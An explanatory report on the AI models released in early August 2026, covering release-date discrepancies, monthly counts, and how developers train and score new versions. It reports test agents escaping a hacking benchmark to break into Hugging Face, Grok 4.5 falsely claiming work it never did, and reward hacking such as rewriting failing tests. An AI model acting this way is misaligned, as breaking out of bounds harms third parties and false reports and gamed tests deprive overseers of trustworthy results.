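# The AI models released in the first twenty days of August 2026

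## What was released, and what the terms mean

In the first twenty days of August 2026, companies in the United States and China released a series of new AI models, programs that produce text, computer code, images or video on request. On 20 August the news site WION counted eleven from seven providers since the start of the month. It named six: Muse Spark 1.2 from Meta, Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, Seed 2.1 Turbo from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok), GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, and the language model Grok 4.6 and image generator Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, called xAI until July). WION added that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come out only in late July, and concluded that models were being released faster than anyone could test them.

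That conclusion raises two separate questions, whether the pace was unusual and whether anyone could test the models in time. Only a comparison with other months can show whether eleven models in twenty days was unusual for 2026. The answer to the second question depends on whether testers needed to finish before customers got a model or only before the developer replaced it, and even the later deadline was short. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* that its previous Flash model had come out three weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, Musk was promising Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks in the same week that Grok 4.6 came out.

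### The eleven models

WION did not name five of the eleven models it reported. The most likely candidates appear in *AI models released in 2026*, a catalogue by LLM Gateway, which resells access to other companies' models.

In the table, a provider is the company or unit that made a model, not a reseller. The release date is the day the provider announced the model as available to customers, so a preview does not count. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A model is open-weight if the provider publishes its weights, which lets anyone with powerful enough computers download, run and alter it. Otherwise, customers can only send requests to a copy that runs on the provider's or its partners' computers.

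| Model | Provider | Kind of model | Release date | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | ByteDance | Language model; also takes images and video | 23 June (reseller) | No |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | InclusionAI, part of Ant Group | Language model | 27 July | Promised for after 3 August |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | Language model; also takes images and video | 3 August | Yes, on 12 August |
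| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | Language model, mainly for coding | 5 August (press) | Not until 15 October |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | Language model | 12 August (press) | None known |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Language model; also takes images, audio and video | 13 August | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Language model, mainly for coding | 14 August (press) | Yes, about two weeks later |
| Qwen Image 3.0 | Alibaba | Image generator | August (reseller) | None known |
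| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | Alibaba | Image generator | August (reseller) | None known |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | Image generator | August (reseller) | None known |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | Video generator | August (reseller) | None known |

The dates without a note come directly from the developers. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8 Max on 3 August, Ant Group (2026) announced Ling 3.0 Flash on 27 July, and Google Cloud's technical documentation, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, gives 13 August for that model. Three more dates come from people who wrote about the launches. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Meta's announcement on 5 August in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. The Grok 4.6 date comes from a SiliconANGLE news story of 12 August, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and the GLM-5.3 date comes from *Qwen3.8-Max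 Lands With A Bang*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

The remaining models are less well documented. The reseller APIYI, in *Seed 2.1 Turbo is live* (2026), dated ByteDance's release of that model to 23 June, and DataNorth's *ByteDance releases Seed 2.1 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo* confirms that customers of ByteDance's cloud service in China could already use it then. Seed 2.1 Turbo, like Ling 3.0 Flash, was therefore released before August, the month in which the count places both. LLM Gateway is the only source for the August dates of the four image and video models, except Grok Imagine Image 2.0, which WION also dates to August.

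Even a firm release date may mark only the first of several steps. Z.AI first opened GLM-5.3 only to subscribers of its coding plan, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported that day. The company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in The Batch. Alibaba's Qwen team posted the weights of Qwen3.8 Max on 12 August, nine days after the model's initial release.

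On 10 August, Meta promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*), and it released one on 15 October (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). The downloadable model differs slightly from the August one. Meta gave it further safety training because people can run it outside the controls on Meta's own services, Arab 48 reported in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The delay and the difference matter for the question about testing, because researchers who hold the weights can examine a model on their own machines for as long as they like, whereas those who rent access depend on the developer to keep offering it.

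### How developers build, run and score a language model

Seven of the eleven are language models, and most of the vocabulary of this field belongs to them.

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then produces its reply one token at a time. Developers quote prices per million tokens and also use tokens to measure how much material a model can take in at once. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts up to a million tokens, which is about 8.4 hours of audio according to Google Cloud.

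Developers train a model in two stages. The long first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Training software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. A base model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers all the later training that shapes behaviour and skill. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

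A new version number doesn't always mean a new base model. Z.AI states in *GLM-5.3*, the model's public download page, that the model shares its base with GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Google DeepMind is less explicit in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card, which is a document where a developer describes a model's training, test results, limits and safety findings. It describes the model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the older card for the architecture and training data. Meta presented Muse Spark 1.2 as an update to Muse Spark 1.1, and SpaceXAI gave SiliconANGLE's readers a similar account of Grok 4.6, which had a longer training run than its predecessor. At least four of the seven language models were therefore revisions of models the same company had released in June or July, so the number of releases is a poor guide to how many models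 were built from scratch.

Developers marketed all seven models for coding or for work as an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a web browser. Each step depends on the result of the last. For example, the model might write some code, run it, get an error message and try again. In Alibaba's own test, Qwen3.8 Max built a piece of software over 16 days by repeatedly writing code, testing it and analysing the logs.

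A model cannot open a file or run a command by itself, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits and carries out its commands. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, and developers now consider this when training models. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding harness, Muse Code, so that they would work best as a pair, according to the announcement that Willison quoted. Z.AI ran many of its tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, a harness made by its competitor Anthropic. An agent's test result depends on both the model and the harness, so two companies' figures for the same test may not be comparable.

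Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much working a model generates before it answers, also makes comparison harder. Most current models can generate such working. More effort usually improves answers to hard problems, but it uses more tokens and takes longer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), lists four levels for Grok 4.6: low, medium, high and xhigh. GLM-5.3 has three (low, high and max), and Z.AI advises anyone who wants to reproduce its test results to leave the setting at max. A customer who picks a lower level to save money gets weaker results than the published ones.

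Those figures come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that testers can compare models on the same work. One example is Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general agent skills. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI describes running each task three times in a sealed-off environment, with a limit of 600 turns and ten hours per run. A separate program then scored what the agent had produced. The three runs could total up to thirty hours per task, so even an automated test can be slow, although a tester with enough computers can run many tasks at once.

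Because no single benchmark covers everything, people who want one number use the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The firm changes the mix from time to time, so scores from different versions of the Index are not comparable. Axios calls the Index closely watched, and Google put it above every other test result in the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models with the same score can have different strengths. In that card, Google DeepMind lists the same Index score for Muse Spark 1.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but Terra is far ahead on long software-engineering tasks, and Muse Spark leads on a test of office-style knowledge work.

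### Where things stood at the end of July

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, led the field at the start of August. In July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026) listed both releases among the main subjects of a newsletter on the month, along with the open-weight Kimi K3. Anthropic was also selling Claude Fable 5, a model from June. Axios placed Grok 4.6 about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, which suggests that Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Sol when both were at their highest effort settings. Both companies held back stronger models, some of which they considered too sensitive to release to the public.

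None of the eleven models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Judging by their scores, some of the companies that released them were closing in on the leaders. But a fund manager told Axios that SpaceXAI and Meta had not caught up, and a Meta employee said that the company still felt behind.

Willison's contents list for July begins with a set of accidental cyberattacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how, in the OpenAI case, agents escaped from the environment of a hacking benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where Alibaba and Z.AI would publish their weights a few weeks later.

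## How the count of eleven was made, and whether the pace was unusual

WION's figure of eleven models from seven providers probably came from LLM Gateway's catalogue, because the totals match and the two share several mistakes. By the developers' own dates, only eight of the eleven came out in the first twenty days of August, but so did at least four models missing from the catalogue. None of these totals was high for 2026, since the catalogue lists an average of about ten models for every twenty days of that year.

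### Where the number came from

On 13 August, LLM Gateway listed nine models under August, the most recent release dated 10 August. Alibaba had three, ByteDance and SpaceXAI had two each, and Meta and InclusionAI had one each. By 19 August, the day before WION's article, LLM Gateway had added pages for Google's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, dated 13 August, and Z.AI's *GLM-5.3*, dated 14 August. Those additions make eleven models from seven providers.

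The matching dates are better evidence than the matching totals, since someone could reach eleven from a different list. WION dated Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 to 6 August, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 to 8 August and Seed 2.1 Turbo to 10 August. LLM Gateway's pages for *Grok 4.6*, *Muse Spark 1.2*, *Grok Imagine Image 2.0* and *Seed 2.1 Turbo* give the same four dates, and at least two of them are badly wrong. Two people who each checked with the developers would often agree on a correct date, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently. OpenRouter, a competing reseller, gives different dates for two of the four models, 11 August in *xAI: Grok Imagine Image 2.0* and 12 August in *ByteDance Seed: Seed 2.1 Turbo*.

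This is still an inference, because WION may have used another list that took its dates from LLM Gateway. The catalogue also doesn't explain WION's statement that the models came from four countries, since all seven providers are American or Chinese.

### Which date is the release date

The resellers' dates often differ from the developers', sometimes by weeks. The catalogue runs from newest to oldest, so when LLM Gateway's exact date for a model is unknown, the dates of the entries above and below it give a range.

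| Model | Developer's date | LLM Gateway's date | OpenRouter's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 23 June | 10 August | 12 August |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 27 July | 2–6 August | None known |
| Seedance 2.5 | 31 July | 6–8 August | None known |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3 August | 2 August | 3 August |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 6 August | None known |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | None known | 8 August | 11 August |
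| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 6 August | None known |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 13 August | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 August | None known |

The largest gap is for Seed 2.1 Turbo. Its developer, ByteDance Seed, confirms the June date in *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), so LLM Gateway's date is nearly seven weeks late. APIYI was already selling access to the model by 21 July.

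LLM Gateway explains its method in *When every LLM was released*. Each entry gives the date of the developer's official release and the date LLM Gateway added the model, which is usually within 48 hours of the release. For Seed 2.1 Turbo, the company seems to have entered a date close to its own listing date as the official one. It was buying access to the model from another reseller, NanoGPT, so it may never have consulted ByteDance's announcement.

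Seedance 2.5 is a less clear-cut mistake. ByteDance first showed the video generator in June and launched it on 31 July, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). People could use it that day in ByteDance's own apps, Jimeng and Doubao Pro, but the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, was not yet available. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) gives the same account. A reseller can't sell a model that has no API, so the later date in the catalogue may be the day one opened. August might be the more useful date for a programmer who wanted to build something with Seedance 2.5, but ByteDance had already released the model to customers in July.

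The one-day differences matter less, and time zones might explain them. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and LLM Gateway's *Qwen3.8 Max* give the release date as 2 August, while OpenRouter's *Qwen: Qwen3.8 Max (0803)* gives 3 August, as does Alibaba.

WION and LLM Gateway dated Grok 4.6 six days too early, an error too large for time zones to explain. SpaceXAI's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), came out on 12 August and described the model as available that day. Customers could use it at once in the coding tools Cursor and Grok Build, through SpaceXAI's API, and through partners including OpenRouter and Vercel.

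Customers of the large cloud companies waited longer. AWS's *Grok 4.6* gives 18 August as the launch date on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. AWS added the model to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work, on 28 August. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* gives 21 August as the launch date there, so a count based on Google Cloud's dates would leave the model out of the first twenty days of August.

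The delay was longer for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave*, a blog post by alckasoc, dates it to 30 April, but Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* gives 27 May, when Google offered it only as a preview. Previews also complicate the August list. *Grok Imagine Image 2.0 now available on Vercel AI Gateway* (Korman, Suárez and Zheng, 2026) announced Grok Imagine Image 2.0 Preview on 8 August. OpenRouter's 11 August entry has no preview label, so that date may be closer to the full release.

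Moving the two ByteDance models and Ling 3.0 Flash to their correct months leaves eight models from five providers. Correcting the date of Grok 4.6 doesn't change the total, because the correct date also falls within the twenty days.

### Which models the catalogue leaves out or counts twice

LLM Gateway lists what it sells. Several models from the same twenty days were missing from its August list:

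- Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta announced on 10 August. Meta includes it among the models on its site for developers.
- MAI-Image-2.6, an image generator. It was in second place on a public leaderboard when Microsoft announced it on 10 August, in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).
- Motif 3, from a South Korean company with 28 employees. TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（8月12日）* covered it on 12 August. Anyone may download its weights for non-commercial research, but businesses must negotiate a licence.
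- Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller relative of Qwen3.8 Max. Alibaba published its weights in August.

Adding these four to the eight gives twelve models from seven providers. The new providers include Microsoft and Motif Technologies, the maker of Motif 3, and South Korea is now the third country on the list. The provider total matches WION's only by coincidence. Twelve is a minimum, since other small developers may have released models that neither the resellers nor the press noticed.

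The catalogue also splits some releases into several entries. Qwen Image 3.0 and Qwen Image 3.0 Pro are two of WION's eleven, although they are versions of one product. In March, LLM Gateway gave Grok 4.20 five entries, covering versions with and without reasoning and several betas. It listed a preview of the video generator Grok Imagine Video 1.5 in May and the finished model in June. But it left Seed 2.1 Pro out of its summer lists, even though ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* presents Pro and Turbo as a pair.

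Some releases are hard to fit into any count. On 20 August, the day of WION's article, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer's name attached. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* describes early clues that pointed to Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. If that was right, Ox Alpha may have been an unfinished version of a model that Zhipu would later release under its own name. Other models change without getting a new name. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that in June ByteDance's cloud business launched Doubao-Seed-Evolving, which it planned to update two to four times a month. A count could include every update, which would add dozens of releases a year from this one product, or only the launch, which would leave out all the later versions.

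By the developers' dates, the total for 1–20 August is therefore between seven and twelve. Counting the two Qwen image models as one and adding nothing to the catalogue gives seven. Counting them separately and adding the four missing models gives twelve. WION's count of eleven is within that range, though it includes three models released in earlier months.

### How August compares with other months

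The best way to judge whether eleven was a lot is to count every month by the same method, even an imperfect one. A longer August list can't fairly be compared with months that nobody has searched as thoroughly. On 13 August, LLM Gateway listed 111 models for 2026, the last of them dated 10 August, the 222nd day of the year. That is an average of one model every two days, or ten every twenty days.

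The table below converts each month's total to a rate per twenty days. The last column counts entries from the same month as one if they differ only in size, speed or mode, as the five versions of Grok 4.20 do. Deciding which entries to combine takes some judgement, so that column's figures are approximate.

| Period in 2026 | Models listed | Per twenty days | Per twenty days, versions merged |
|---|---|---|---|
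| January | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| February | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| March | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| April | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| May | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| June | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| July | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 1–20 August (WION's count) | 11 | 11 | 10 |

When versions are counted separately, August was level with June and July and well behind March and April. Merging them moves August closer to the top, tied with June and one model ahead of April, because many of the spring releases were variants. This partly supports the impression that August was busy, but a difference of one or two models is too small to mean much.

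Chance alone would often produce a total this high. If releases came independently at a steady average of ten every twenty days, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, would give about a 42% chance of eleven or more in any twenty-day period. The monthly totals range from 6 to 22, which is more variation than the formula predicts, so crowded periods should be even more common.

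The first ten days of August look more unusual on their own. The catalogue lists nine models for those days, nearly twice the average rate. However, the nine include the three models with late dates, and only two more entries followed by 19 August.

Misdated entries affect the yearly average less than the monthly totals. Moving Seed 2.1 Turbo from August to June changes two monthly totals but leaves 111 models in 222 days. A bigger problem is that LLM Gateway keeps adding models to past months. Its entry for *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* has a release date of 6 August but was not yet on the list on 13 August. Earlier months had had more time to fill up by then, so August looked quieter than it eventually would.

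By 9 October, a later version of the catalogue listed 184 models for 2026, or about thirteen every twenty days, and 186 for the whole of 2025, or about ten. Eleven models in twenty days was therefore ordinary for 2026 and would have been in 2025 too. The catalogue lists only 49 models for 2024, which suggests that the main increase came between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 count may be too low, though, because a reseller has little reason to keep offering models that customers no longer use.

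October had started faster than August, with eleven models in nine days. The number in one model's name, Reka Edge 2603, looks like a version date of March 2026, so late listings may have inflated October's total as well.

The pace in August was not exceptional, so if testers could not keep up with eleven models in twenty days, as WION worries, they had the same problem in March, April, June and July.

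### What other lists show

All of these rates come from one company's stock, so lists that other people made for other purposes are a useful comparison. The blogger alckasoc counted eight flagship models, each from a different developer, in the 19 days from 12 to 30 April, and called it the densest stretch on record. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6.

Qwen3.8 Max, Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 could reasonably be called flagships, and Gemini 3.7 Flash would make five on a generous reading. April was therefore clearly busier for major language models than the first twenty days of August. The April list includes MiniMax M2.7 because its weights came out on 12 April, although customers had been able to use the model since 18 March. Without it, the list still has seven flagships, all released within fifteen days.

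The comparison also shows gaps in LLM Gateway's coverage. The catalogue's 2026 list, as it stood on 13 August, omits two of alckasoc's eight models, Qwen3.5-Omni and Mistral Medium 3.5. It also omits every other model from Mistral, a French company, so more models were released in the spring than the catalogue lists.

The lists disagree most about May. A company blog post, Codersera's *AI Model Releases* (2026), calls it the busiest month of the year so far, with more models in three weeks than in the whole first quarter. The reseller LLM Gateway lists seven models for May and 39 for the first quarter. The lists differ partly because Codersera starts its "May" in late April, counts additions to Grok called Skills and Connectors among SpaceXAI's updates, and includes models that LLM Gateway didn't carry, such as Cohere's Command A+. LLM Gateway's count for May is probably too low, but Codersera's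 claim is hard to check because it gives no comparable list for the first quarter.

The Indian daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major proprietary models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, or between five and six every twenty days. Only two of WION's eleven, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, came from those companies. By Amar Ujala's count, the four companies had released 44 models in 2026 by 18 November, an average of just under three every twenty days. Their pace was slightly below that average in early August and about twice the average in the autumn.

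## How a developer makes a new version in a few weeks

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash 23 days after Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and 35 days later SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. Developers can work this fast because they keep the base model and change only the training that follows it. Starting from scratch takes much longer. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its model architecture, training methods and data before it released the first Muse Spark in April, according to Fortune (2026).

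A developer can also start work on a new version before it releases the previous one, so the gap between the two releases is shorter than the time spent on the new version. In one stage of training Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI used data generated as late as June. If June was the cut-off, the company had that data ready at least a week before releasing Grok 4.5 and six weeks before releasing Grok 4.6.

### How SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6

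SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family", so each has about 1.5 trillion weights. Pretraining is the expensive part of making a model that large. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a document for the European Union market, reports that the training data included more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

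SpaceXAI did not repeat that work for Grok 4.6. The EU summary lists the model as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5", developed from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The pretraining data for both models also ends in January 2026, according to the newer card and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

Developers save many checkpoints during training, and SpaceXAI has not said which one it used. It probably used one from before Grok 4.5's post-training, because the company put Grok 4.6 through all the later stages again, in the same order.

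#### Supplemental training

The first of those stages was supplemental training, also called midtraining. It normally works like pretraining but uses much less material, which is more carefully chosen.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on text written by other models, high-quality engineering text, and anonymised records of people's work in Cursor, the coding tool whose maker Musk's company bought in June. SpaceXAI selected the model-written text to teach reasoning and advanced technical concepts. The training run was longer than the one for Grok 4.5 and used a better optimizer, the rule that determines how far to move each weight after an error.

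This stage gives the same 1.5 trillion weights new values. The model is now better at predicting engineering text but is not yet a good assistant. SpaceXAI described the result as a stronger foundation for the two stages that followed.

If the model-written texts contain mistakes, the new model learns to predict those mistakes. Too much material on one subject can also weaken its skills in other subjects, because all of a model's skills depend on the same weights. Developers usually mix in general text to limit the damage, but SpaceXAI has not published its mixture.

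Cursor had already tested a similar approach with its coding model Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in The Batch, Cursor started with the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, continued pretraining on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own harness. A company can therefore skip the initial pretraining, the most expensive stage, and still produce a competitive coding model.

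#### Supervised fine-tuning

For an agent, each example in supervised fine-tuning is a trajectory, a full record of one attempt at a task. The record includes the instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and their results.

People can write such examples, but a long trajectory may take an expert hours. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 generate them instead. It collected trajectories in science, software engineering and office work, using different harnesses and levels of reasoning effort. Other models then checked them, and the company discarded the ones with problems. A developer with enough computers can generate a huge number of examples this way in days, which is one of the main reasons a new version can follow so quickly.

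Training goes through each example token by token. Suppose the next token in an example begins a command that runs a test, and the model gives that token a probability of 20%. The software calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, here −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once the model gives the token a probability of 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. After many such steps, the model tends to behave as shown in the examples.

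A new model can learn from an older one's work and still surpass it, because the developer can keep only the successful attempts. If the older model solves a task 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds. The new model can therefore learn from successful examples of tasks that the older model usually fails.

The same method can pass on the older model's faults. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every step in an example, including bad steps that the checks missed. Grok 4.5, for example, sometimes reported work it had never done. It scored 84% on FalseClaimBench, SpaceXAI's test for this fault, where 100% means that every claim was true. A trajectory that ends with a confident but false report can look like a success unless the checker compares the report with the files. The checks may also miss some kinds of fault, especially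 if the checking model is closely related to the one that wrote the examples.

Nobody outside SpaceXAI can tell whether Grok 4.6 inherited this fault, because its card has no FalseClaimBench result. Even a matching score would be weak evidence of inheritance. To show it, researchers would need to find that the two models make the same individual mistakes more often than unrelated models do.

#### Reinforcement learning

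Fine-tuned models imitate, so they rarely find a method that is missing from their examples. Reinforcement learning can take them further. SpaceXAI has not published its exact method, but a common one repeats these steps:

1. The software gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and starts several attempts. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random from the ones the model rates as likely.
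2. A scorer grades each finished attempt. For code, it can run a set of tests. For a report or a presentation, another model may compare the result with a list of requirements.
3. The software compares each score with the average for the group. If two of eight attempts pass and a pass is worth one point, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average, and each failure is 0.25 below.
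4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, in proportion to those differences.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

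SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on tasks in general coding and office work. It also built environments for web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimisation (speeding up the small programs that run a model's calculations on its chips). The rewards came from both human judgements and automated scoring. This stage produced the finished model.

The best-known problem at this stage is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get a high score without doing the task. An agent that has to make a failing test pass could rewrite the test, for example. SpaceXAI's engineers see reward hacking often enough that the company included diagnosing it in an internal benchmark of their daily work. Long tasks can also slow training, because an attempt can take hours and the software can't use it for training until the scorer has graded it.

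### What changed between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The Grok 4.6 card compares the two models on many tests. In the table, both models run at high reasoning effort.

| Test | What it measures | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal projects | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Difficult tasks in a terminal | 15.7% | 26.0% |
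| CADGenBench | Computer-aided design | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| KernelBenchInternal v1.1 | Writing faster chip programs | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | Very long software projects | 29.4% | 31.9% |
| BixBench | Biology questions that need computation | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| DeepSearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the main mistake in a lab procedure | 87.0% | 79.6% |
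| Hallucination (lower is better) | Answers with unsupported claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

Most of Grok 4.6's large gains were in areas where SpaceXAI had built training tasks, including coding, office projects, design and kernels. Its results were weaker in searching, factual accuracy and laboratory procedures. It also did slightly worse on some safety measures, including a test of honesty under pressure.

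The new training may have caused these losses by changing weights that the older skills also depended on. This is more likely than the model having copied faults from Grok 4.5, which produced the examples but had better scores. SpaceXAI has not published an explanation.

SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.6 for long-running work, and in its own trials it saw the model check its results more often during long tasks. But the model's score on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take several hours and millions of tokens, rose only 2.5 percentage points, to 31.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 50.0% and Kimi K3 scored 48.1%. Grok 4.6 compared better on office work. It came first on OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about workplace documents, with 63.2% against 60.9% for Opus 5. It also came first on a benchmark of long legal tasks, although with only 15.8%.

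SpaceXAI also tried using Grok 4.6 in its own development. It asked an unfinished version of the model to speed up the software that runs the company's chat service. In five hours, the model tested 297 changes and submitted seven. Engineers put three into use, which made the software process prompts 3.1% faster and generate replies 1.5% faster. These gains are small, but engineers would otherwise have had to find them by hand.

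### What Google disclosed about Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google has published much less about how it trained Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind mentions "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" in the model card but doesn't name any. In its announcement, Google credited "algorithmic innovations" and feedback from developers, and said it planned to use the same innovations in future models. These innovations could be a new form of reinforcement learning, a better way of scoring attempts or something else.

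For the architecture and training data, Google refers readers to an older card, but that card doesn't help much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), which refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. That card leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November 2025. A customer who wants to know what is inside the August model has to go back through four older cards and nine months, and still won't learn what Google changed in the last three weeks.

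Google DeepMind gives the model a knowledge cut-off of March 2026, but warns that in some subjects its knowledge may end in January 2025, as with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Most likely, the base model was trained on older data, and later training updated its knowledge of only some subjects.

The scores are the best guide to what changed. All of those in the table come from the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

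| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | 48.6% | 65.3% | +16.7 |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 33.8% | 47.9% | +14.1 |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 17.0% | 30.4% | +13.4 |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding expert documents | 22.0% | 34.0% | +12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | General agent skills | 5.4% | 14.9% | +9.5 |
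| FrontierCode 1.1 | Quality of finished code | 34.4% | 43.6% | +9.2 |
| HLE-Verified | Expert questions in many subjects | 51.2% | 53.6% | +2.4 |
| Agent's Last Exam | Professional tasks on a computer | 24.2% | 26.3% | +2.1 |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | 84.2% | 85.4% | +1.2 |
| CharXiv, without tools | Reading complex charts | 85.2% | 84.5% | −0.7 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash improved most at work that takes many steps. It improved little or not at all at reading charts, watching videos and answering expert questions, which depend more on perception and knowledge. GDP.pdf is a partial exception, because it tests documents and the model still made a large gain on it. The model gained only two points on Agent's Last Exam, even though it tests multi-step agent tasks.

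The new model may have improved partly because it works longer on each task. Google said the model puts more effort into planning and using tools, but the card gives no token counts that would show how much this contributed.

### What Meta and ByteDance disclosed

#### Muse Spark 1.2

*Life After Llama*, another article in The Batch, reported that Meta's first Muse Spark did well on some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but poorly on coding and agent work. Meta tried to correct these weaknesses in the next two versions. Its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) described training that version to divide projects among several agents and to work in many different harnesses. Version 1.2 followed 27 days later and concentrated on coding.

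Meta listed three changes in training. It used much more computing power on coding tasks and made the tasks more varied, according to the announcement that Willison quoted. It trained the model jointly with Muse Code, partly using what it called rejection-sampled trajectories. These are the good attempts kept after generating several, as in the eight-attempt example above. The training also covered compaction, in which an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space for more.

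*Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) describes the third change, a self-improvement loop. Muse Spark 1.1 generated difficult coding tasks and graded candidate solutions to them, and Meta trained version 1.2 on the results. This goes further than SpaceXAI's use of Grok 4.5, because Muse Spark 1.1 supplied both the tasks and the grades. If it judged code poorly, both could reflect that.

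Meta has not said outright that the base model stayed the same, and it has not published the model's size or architecture. But it called the release an update to Muse Spark 1.1, and every change it listed is a post-training change.

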